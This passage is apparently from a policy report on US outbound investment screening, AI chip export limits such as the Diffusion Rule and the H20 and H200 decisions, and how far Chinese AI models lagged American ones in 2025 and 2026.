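- It adds biotechnology, with bans on investment in companies that use biological systems to make medicines or biofuels and in developers of brain-computer interfaces, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) details. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to begin by asking for notices, since officials had long said they didn't know where to draw a technical line in this field. The Treasury mostly did without one.
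- High-bandwidth memory and optical parts for AI data centres join the banned list, while makers of ordinary chips still require only a notice.
- A deal that would only need a notice becomes illegal if the company, or an affiliate, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
- The rule would reach companies that a Chinese person can direct by contract or otherwise, and would look at where a company does its main business whatever its formal headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks this is meant to prevent another Manus.

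The last change best addresses the Manus problem, because moving a company's registered office to Singapore would no longer do much to avoid screening if its engineers stayed in Beijing. It doesn't address companies that move their operations as well.

Accounts differ on how the rule would treat small deals. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that it would apply only above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) describes the $50,000 floor as an exemption only from notices, so a banned investment would be illegal at any size. The difference matters to organisations like Plug and Play, which often make very small investments. Amidi's $92,478 would be above the floor on either reading.

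Comments are due by 7 December 2026. The proposal is not retroactive, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), and the limits of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 apply until a final rule replaces them.

### Europe, Britain and Asia

If only American investors have to stay away, others can take their place. On 15 January 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU law, recommended that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to the start of 2021. It asked for a progress report by July 2025 and a full one by the end of June 2026, and would decide on further action only after seeing the results. The recommendation had no compute limit and gave nobody the power to block a deal. Reviewing first was reasonable, since most European governments didn't know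 how much of this investment there was. It also meant that for at least 18 months a German fund could make investments that were illegal for an American one.

Britain has no separate programme either. In May 2024 it explained in guidance that its existing law on takeovers and national security can apply to some investments abroad, for example if a British company puts technology into a foreign joint venture. Japan requires advance notice of outward investment in only a few industries, such as weapons and fishing. South Korea controls transfers of technologies it has designated as important to the nation, including through deals with foreign companies, but doesn't screen investment in Chinese AI companies generally.

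Taiwan used capability thresholds for investment in China long before the United States did. In 2002 it allowed its chipmakers to build factories there but limited them to older, 8-inch wafers and features of 0.25 micrometres or larger. It lowered the minimum feature size to 0.18 micrometres at the end of 2006. When it let companies build plants for larger wafers in 2015, it required the technology to be at least one generation behind what they were using in Taiwan. This limit loosened automatically as the industry advanced. It worked because the government regulated a few large companies with factories on the island and could see what technology they were using. The US Treasury could have tied its AI limit to the largest known American models in a similar way, but investors would then have had to estimate the training compute of those models as well as that of the model they were screening,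 and both figures are secret.

Rhodium Group expects the United States to press its trading partners to adopt matching rules. The October proposal gives the United States another reason to do so, because it would make Americans less convenient to employ as executives at foreign companies. They would personally have to notify the Treasury of certain deals that they knowingly direct.

### How much investment there was to stop

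American investors were once important to Chinese AI. According to CSET, they took part in 401 deals between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all investments in Chinese AI companies. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of the money the companies raised, but an unknown part of the $40.2 billion came from Chinese and other investors.

American venture investment in China had fallen sharply before the rule existed. The data firm PitchBook put it at $32.9 billion in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022, the year before Biden signed his order. China's crackdown on its own technology companies, a worldwide slump in venture funding and the expectation of American restrictions all happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

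The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the October proposal, gives the only official count since then. It reports about 100 notifications for chips and AI together in the programme's first 21 months, or about five a month. A low number could mean that the rule scared investors off, that they had already left, or that some failed to report. The Treasury says it has been watching investments that may have been illegal or unreported, but doesn't say how many it found.

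Some critics argue that the screen is redundant because China has plenty of its own money. DeepSeek trained V3 with funds from its founder's hedge fund, and Alibaba can pay for Qwen out of its profits. Chips limited companies like these more than capital did. Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee until January 2025, wanted sanctions on named companies instead of rules for whole industries. With sanctions, investors don't have to guess how much compute a company used for training, but the government has to identify each company first, and officials may not hear of a start-up until it is a year old.

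Other critics find the screen too narrow, and their best example is the exclusion of listed shares. Two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. An American who would have had to report a private stake in such a company can generally buy its shares on the exchange without reporting the purchase. The 2026 proposal keeps an exclusion for stock purchases.

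Whether this is a serious gap depends on what an American investor contributes besides money. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can." If the problem is money, the exclusion is hard to defend, at least for new shares, because the company receives what buyers pay for them. If the problem is the advice and introductions that come with a private investment, the exclusion is sensible, and the case against Amidi is stronger than the sum involved suggests. The $92,478 is a small amount for a robotics company, but Plug and Play's business is finding customers for start-ups. Training compute does not measure how much money or help an investor provides.

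## From country quotas to licensed chip sales in China, January 2025 to January 2026

Until January 2025, an American company could ship any number of H100s to Poland or Malaysia without a licence. BIS's limits applied to each chip separately, and for most of the world they didn't consider how many chips a buyer had in total. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that took those totals into account. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, and spent much of 2025 deciding which chips companies could sell to China.

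### Quotas by country

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company would have needed permission to send any chip above the main October 2023 limits to any country. How easily it got permission depended on the destination. BIS trusted 18 partners most, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could buy without a licence once they had certified, among other things, that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a leading AI model. BIS would still normally refuse permission for China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country, from Switzerland to India, had a quota.

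BIS measured the quotas in total TPP, the sum of all the chips' scores. The last column converts them to the equivalent number of H100s, each of which scores 15,832.

| Buyer in a quota country | Total TPP | About this many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| The whole country, through ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
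| One approved company, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved company, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The quota totals are all very close to a round number of H100s, so BIS presumably decided how many chips to allow and multiplied by the H100's TPP. Because the quotas are set in TPP, they don't loosen as chips improve. The national quota covers about 50,000 H100s but only about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200, which has a TPP of 36,000.

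The allowance for small buyers, 1,700 H100s, was cautious. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take nearly five years to complete 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs at the time. A country that put its entire quota of 50,000 into one data centre could do it in about two months. BIS expected the national quotas to support any model short of the most advanced. That was optimistic for 2025 and more plausible for 2027, by which time the leading developers would have moved on to more advanced models.

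Buyers could have evaded the small allowance by setting up more companies, since 30 companies could together buy as much as the national quota. BIS tried to prevent this by excluding distributors, making each buyer certify how much it had already received, and requiring sellers to report shipments of more than about 200 H100s.

Companies that wanted more could apply for approved status, which required an intensive review of their security and their business with China. BIS set the quotas for approved companies from outside the 18 partners to keep them about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. It scheduled these quotas to rise eightfold in two years because it expected those clusters to grow that fast. American and partner companies could instead put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one quota country and no more than 25% outside the partner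 group, and the American ones had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits needed no schedule because they were percentages, which didn't have to be updated as chips improved.

BIS first justified these rules as a response to smuggling. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips that they couldn't import directly, and a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where large orders were going. The quotas also gave foreign governments a reason to negotiate, because BIS could double the quota of a country that promised to protect the chips. Finally, BIS argued that delaying the spread of the largest clusters by a year would allow time to learn what each generation of models could do before many countries could train one.

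### The control on model weights

The same rule created the first American export control on model weights, which are the trained parameters of an AI model. A leading model takes thousands of chips months to train, but its finished weights can be copied onto an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission and can more easily remove its safeguards, such as those against helping with a biological weapon.

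BIS required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more, and normally refused licences outside the partner group. The requirement also covered models that foreign companies had trained on American chips. Customers abroad could still use any model over the internet, because BIS was worried about where the weights were stored and who could steal them.

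Unusually, BIS explained why it set the threshold no lower and no higher. It said a lower limit would have been ineffective because models below 10^26 operations were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers. It also said government experts agreed that models at 10^26 would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. These reasons match the Stanford method, which uses foreign availability as the lower bound and dangerous use as the upper bound. Outsiders could check the lower bound fairly easily, but the upper bound rested on a forecast about the next generation of models, and BIS didn't publish the evidence behind it. BIS did acknowledge that training compute was only a proxy and said it would consider better measures.

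Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for the time being their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. A company could also adapt a published model using up to 2 × 10^25 further operations or 25% of the operations used in the original training, whichever was greater, and export the result freely.

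The limit for closed models was supposed to rise as the best open model improved. A closed model was exempt if training it had taken fewer operations than would be needed to match the most capable open model on a set of widely used tests. If somebody published an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the limit would rise to that number. The reasoning was that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model if they could download a better one.

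This was the most sensible updating mechanism that BIS had yet attached to a threshold, because the limit would follow foreign availability without a new rule each time. But the number of operations needed to match a model depends on the developer's methods, and BIS itself observed that closed developers were getting more capability from the same computation by using methods they kept secret. One company might match the open model with 10^26 operations where another needed 3 × 10^26, and the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, which were to advise on this, would have had to decide which company's figure to use. The mechanism also meant that any developer, including a Chinese one, could loosen the American control by publishing a strong model.

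### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries with quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers if they couldn't rely on American ones. Two European commissioners complained on the day it came out, because BIS had put 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the trusted group even though goods move freely among all 27.

The critics' argument about Chinese suppliers was premature at best. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Four countries' quotas together would have allowed that many H100s, and Huawei's chips were slower and in demand in China. A better objection was that every country got the same quota regardless of population, which gave Luxembourg one H100 for about every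 14 people and India one for every 29,000. India could have got more through approved companies, but only by persuading companies to go through an American security review.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule burdened companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. The formal repeal came much later. In the week of the announcement, press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what its quota would have allowed over three years. Unlike a uniform quota, a deal like this can be adjusted for a country's size and security, but a government without a deal can't work out how many chips it will be allowed.

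### The H20

During the argument over quotas, Nvidia was selling Chinese companies large numbers of its H20 chip. The H20 does arithmetic slowly, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second is higher than the H100's.

Fast memory helps because a language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the active parameters from memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the H20 runs models 20% faster than the H100, which nearly matches its advantage in memory speed. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. By a rough calculation that assumes one byte per parameter, the H100 becomes faster than the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users.

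BIS knew that memory bandwidth mattered. In the Diffusion Rule, it had told officials reviewing notices of slower chips to check whether the bandwidth exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second. The H20's bandwidth is four times that, but its TPP was so low that sellers didn't have to submit a notice.

IFP argued in the spring of 2025 that running models had become part of developing them. Developers now have a model write its own training data and reward it for good answers, and newer models reason at length before they reply. The H20 does all of this well. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, which would have more than doubled the number of H20s in China. IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, reached about 60% of the H100's speed at running models, so the buyers had no good substitute.

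IFP also thought the sales were probably illegal already. BIS's separate limit on supercomputers, 200 petaflops, covers the H20. Each chip performs 74 trillion operations a second in its fast 32-bit format, so a cluster of about 2,700 reaches the limit. To stay below it, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 data centres. The argument is strong for the order as a whole, because AI companies gain a lot from putting chips together. The evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule is weaker. IFP calculated that one of Tencent's models would have taken at least four months to train on a cluster of permitted size, but Tencent hadn't said how long the training took.

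In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chip could be used in supercomputers. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed of communication with other chips, or a combination of the two. This restored the transfer test that BIS had dropped in 2023 and added a memory test. Press reports later put the memory bandwidth limit at 1,400 gigabytes a second, just above the 1,398 of Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D.

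The licence requirement was a real barrier for about three months. In July the US government promised to approve sales of Nvidia's H20, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as only the company's fourth-best chip. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China.

The payment was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging for licence applications. The 15% charge also did nothing to address the concern raised in April that the H20 was likely to end up in a Chinese military supercomputer. Hardly any money changed hands. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying, and H20 sales were roughly $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

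### A threshold that follows China

Lutnick's phrase "fourth best" measures an exported chip against other American chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, pointed out in a letter to Lutnick that August that under such a rule China gets a better chip whenever American companies improve theirs. He proposed a "rolling technical threshold" with two parts:

1. American companies could sell China chips only marginally better than the best it can make in commercial quantities. BIS would compare total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly intelligence assessment of Chinese chips.
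2. China's total AI computing power, homemade and imported, would stay at or below 10% of America's.

The same technical threshold would apply to chips rented through American cloud companies, and American buyers would get priority. Moolenaar wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware without helping them compete with American AI companies.

The quality limit turns the Stanford studies' lower bound into a rule. BIS would no longer set a number and wait for it to become obsolete. The comparison is harder to make than the letter suggests, because a chip can be ahead on one metric and behind on another. Outside estimates put the Ascend 910C's TPP at about 12,000 and its memory bandwidth at 3,200 gigabytes a second. The H20 has a fifth of that TPP and 25% more memory bandwidth. Whether that counts as a marginal improvement depends on how BIS would weigh the four metrics,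 which Moolenaar didn't specify. He also left "commercially relevant scale" undefined, so it is unclear whether Huawei making 50,000 of a chip would be enough to move the limit.

The 10% limit leaves this much room for sales:

room for sales = 10% of American computing power − what China has made − what China has already bought

Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of computing power, and China has made 40 and bought 30. Under the 10% limit, American companies can sell China another 30. If American computing power then doubles and China makes another 30 units, American companies can sell another 100. The limit therefore tightens only if China makes more than one new unit for every ten that America adds. If China's own production exceeded 10% of the American total, American sales would stop, and the limit could not restrict China's computing power any further.

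Both totals would be estimates. Moolenaar compared Huawei's 200,000 chips with the 14 million that American companies were deploying that year, but a count of chips does not measure their speed. His total for China also leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Under this proposal, Chinese buyers would qualify for better American chips as China's own chips improved, but for fewer of them as China's output grew. A Chinese government that wanted imports would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the quality of its best chip and hide how many chips the country was making. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to praise Huawei's chips. The intelligence assessment would presumably be secret, so exporters and outside researchers couldn't check the resulting number. Still, this was the only 2025 proposal that limited both quality and quantity and gave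 a reason for each limit.

### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, as JD Supra reports. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and faster memory. BIS put the policy into law in January with its case-by-case review of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The table compares several chips with those limits, using the makers' published specifications.

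| Chip | TPP | Share of the limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

Limits of 16,000 and 5,000 would have been enough if the government had wanted to admit only the H200. The higher limits also let AMD sell its chip, which is 81 points below the TPP limit. BIS had similarly based the 2022 and 2023 limits on the A100, but it set them just below that chip's performance to stop its sale.

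A limit drawn around a product is easy to apply because the government has already decided the result, so nobody has to argue about what counts as an operation. But such a limit can't be evidence that chips below it are safe. BIS gave no analysis of what a Chinese laboratory could do with a chip scoring 20,900 that it couldn't do with one scoring 10,000. It justified the policy by citing America's need to keep its technological lead, and relied on the conditions attached to each sale to protect that lead.

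Under one of those conditions, a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter has to explain any change to its specifications since launch. Nvidia therefore couldn't design a new chip to score 20,999, just under the limit. Chips designed this way had been a problem for every earlier limit. The volume cap also prevents this, because it limits exports to half of what American customers have received, so a model made only for China couldn't be exported at all.

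However, the cap only loosely limits China's total computing power. China can buy one H200 for every two sold in America, so it can end up with a third of all the H200s in the two countries. Its share of all computing power would be lower because American companies also have newer chips that China can't buy, but the rule doesn't limit that share to Moolenaar's 10%. The cap also applies to each model separately, so China is allowed to buy many units of a chip that sold well in America years ago.

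Besides promising not to delay American orders, the exporter must certify that the sales won't divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American customers. Taken literally, this would be hard for Nvidia to promise because, as IFP had pointed out in the H20 dispute, Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so making chips for China took capacity from other customers. Nvidia could answer that H200 production uses older lines or parts that its newest chips don't need, but BIS would have to take much of that on trust.

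Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the specifications. The test adds little for a well-known product like the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. But according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS still presumes it will refuse sales to China from anywhere other than the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, and Nvidia owes a 25% tariff on them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export policy. The government thus collects its share as an import duty, probably because the 15% agreement had looked so much like a tax on exports.

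The buyer also must not be a military user or let one use the chips remotely, and it must screen its cloud customers. The exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes its Qwen models for anyone to download, so the condition, on its face, would stop it from publishing a Qwen model trained on H200s. A year earlier, BIS had exempted open-weight models from its own control on weights. American officials would probably struggle to find out which chips in an Alibaba data centre had trained a given model.

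### Congress and the H20 line

Many Republicans in Congress disliked the policy. On 19 December Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the bill would require the government to notify Congress before any chip at least as capable as the H20 is sold to adversaries, much as it does for large arms sales. The bill also uses an existing product as its threshold, and it leaves open what "capable" means for a chip that is slow at arithmetic but fast at reading memory.

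Witnesses and lawmakers at a hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all of them warned that more American chips could greatly help its AI and its armed forces, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

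### What China bought in 2026

The best evidence on how BIS used its new discretion comes from licence records for December 2025 to May 2026, which Mast made public in November. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling.

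The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former American official, doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the applications for national security, because over 30% of the chips went to companies on that list. His figure matches the share of chips approved (272,000 of 879,000, or 31%), though he spoke of chips already sent. BIS's condition defines a military user more narrowly than the Pentagon's list does, so the approvals didn't necessarily break the January rule, but they make it look less strict than its conditions suggest.

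Few of these chips reached the mainland. The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments, and Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers now had licences.

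Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) quoted the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. In August, China began to let some in, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of the chips the United States had approved for it outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, a small fraction of what the United States had approved for Tencent or Alibaba.

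That month, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, citing two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the figure is right, these chips had already passed the last point at which BIS could stop them. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to 25 October, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, which is roughly 90,000 chips at the reported price of about $27,000 each. Either Nvidia and its partners still owned most of the stock in Hong Kong, or the sources had the number wrong.

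On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason. The most likely reason is Beijing's restrictions, since the American licences were still available and Chinese companies were short of computing power.

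Lutnick and Moolenaar had assumed that China would buy American chips if they were somewhat better than its own. Chinese companies did want them, but their government preferred to protect demand for Huawei's chips, even if that slowed AI development in the meantime, and it could do so without publishing a threshold. Its import restrictions also gave Chinese chipmakers the protected market that critics of export controls had expected American limits to create.

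## Chinese AI under the chip limits, 2025 and 2026: did the thresholds track capability?

Supporters of the chip limits have argued that the limits held back China's best models, the amount of AI that China can run, and its military use of AI. Evidence for one of these claims often has no bearing on the others. For example, a country can have a model nearly as good as the world's best but too few chips to offer it to everyone who wants it, and a navy can pick out enemy ships with a model far too small for any compute threshold to cover.

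### DeepSeek's chips and costs

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of its V3 model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many chips.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, and the main run took about 54 days. Two short later stages brought the total to 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many. Turning V3 into R1 used 512 H800s and cost another $294,000.

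The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At roughly $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million. DeepSeek's parent company had also built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, many of them H20s, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion.

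V3 is good evidence that the October 2022 limit was weak. The H800 fell outside that limit only because of its slow links, and DeepSeek's engineers found ways to work around them. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data and arranged the work so that the chips calculated while the data moved. But BIS banned the H800 in October 2023, 14 months before V3 came out, so V3 is much weaker evidence about the 2023 limits, whose effect would appear only as Chinese companies outgrew the chips they already had.

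DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power for the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training run. That explanation is somewhat more credible because it admitted a weakness in a new product, although companies do have reasons to exaggerate shortages.

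### Measuring the lag

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. He had an interest in saying so, as a competitor and a supporter of the controls, but *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks more than 300 models, puts the lag at a similar 9.8 months, matching V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

Researchers usually make such measurements by taking a new model's score on a set of tests and looking up when a leading model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that R1 was 130 days behind at release. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

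Specialised tests usually show a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity in October 2026. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It scored 160, between two OpenAI models released in March and April, while the leading models had by then reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

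The choice of method can matter more than the choice of model. Here is what four comparisons found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026:

| Who measured it | Kind of test | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General index | 2.2 months |
| AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute | Short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | A long simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
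| CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Several subjects combined | About 8 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the two British figures. The short tasks each test one skill. The long task has 32 steps across a network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours, so a model has to plan and sustain its work. AISI tested fewer networks than short tasks and regards the network results as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of the plan. The American figure comes from CAISI, which compares the best Chinese and American models directly.

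Public tests also overstate the ability of models whose developers have practised on them. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten on those with secret questions. The measured lag also depends on whether tests are combined into one index. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on the date in the title. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

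The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Averaging over many months smooths out this variation. Epoch AI's average for the first five months of 2026 was four months on its general index.

A lag in months also depends on how quickly the leaders are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of task that open and closed models can complete. The closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long, and that length doubles every 5.5 months, so

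months behind = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4

If the closed models' task length doubled every three months, the same difference in ability would be a lag of 2.4 months. The lag can therefore shrink because the closed models are improving faster.

A gap of a few months can still matter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test in July 2026 of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Raschka puts that model 95 days behind at release. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code and asked it to build attacks. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. On a simulated company network, it finished one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off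 the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got those results.

On balance, China's best published models in 2026 were three to eight months behind the best American models on sale. Every method found a lag, but it was far too short to keep any particular ability out of China for long. The sources agree less about the trend. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* likewise estimates that the general lag fell from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. *How far behind are open models?* instead finds that the lag was smallest when R1 came out.

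### Why training compute and ability drift apart

The amount of computation needed for a given ability falls as developers find better methods. If it halves at a steady rate, then

computation needed = original computation × (1/2)^(months passed ÷ halving time)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The Treasury's limit of 10^25 operations for banned investments took effect in January 2025. At the estimated rate, by December 2026, 23 months later, a developer could match a model trained at that limit in January 2025 with about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. The range of halving times gives 4 × 10^23 to 3.2 × 10^24. Even the highest of these figures is slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3, which was well under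 the limit.

The eight-month estimate is an average, and developers with few chips may progress more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain came from methods that help large training runs more than small ones.

These rates help explain how a large shortage of chips can produce a short lag. Suppose that the leaders' training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and that better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much after a year. The leaders' effective computation then grows nearly 13-fold a year. If a rival knows the same methods and its runs grow at the same pace but are always smaller, its lag is:

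| Rival's computation as a share of the leader's | Lag |
|---|---|
| One half | 3.3 months |
| One fifth | 7.6 months |
| One tenth | 10.9 months |

By a rough calculation, a rival with between a half and a fifth of the leader's computing power would trail by three to eight months, which matches the measured lags. This is enough to refute the common argument that a short lag proves the limits had little effect on Chinese developers' computing power. By the same calculation, doubling the shortage again would extend the United States' lead by only about three months.

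A rival can also save computation by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek tested this on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest when DeepSeek trained it directly, by rewarding correct answers, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with R1. Much of the second version's ability came from R1, whose training used far more compute, but an ordinary count of the second version's training compute leaves out R1's training.

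American companies say that Chinese developers distill American models, which means training their own models on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's answers. To the extent that the accusations are true, American computing power is helping to train Chinese models, and chip limits don't prevent that. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for overtaking, though, because somebody has to train the better model first.

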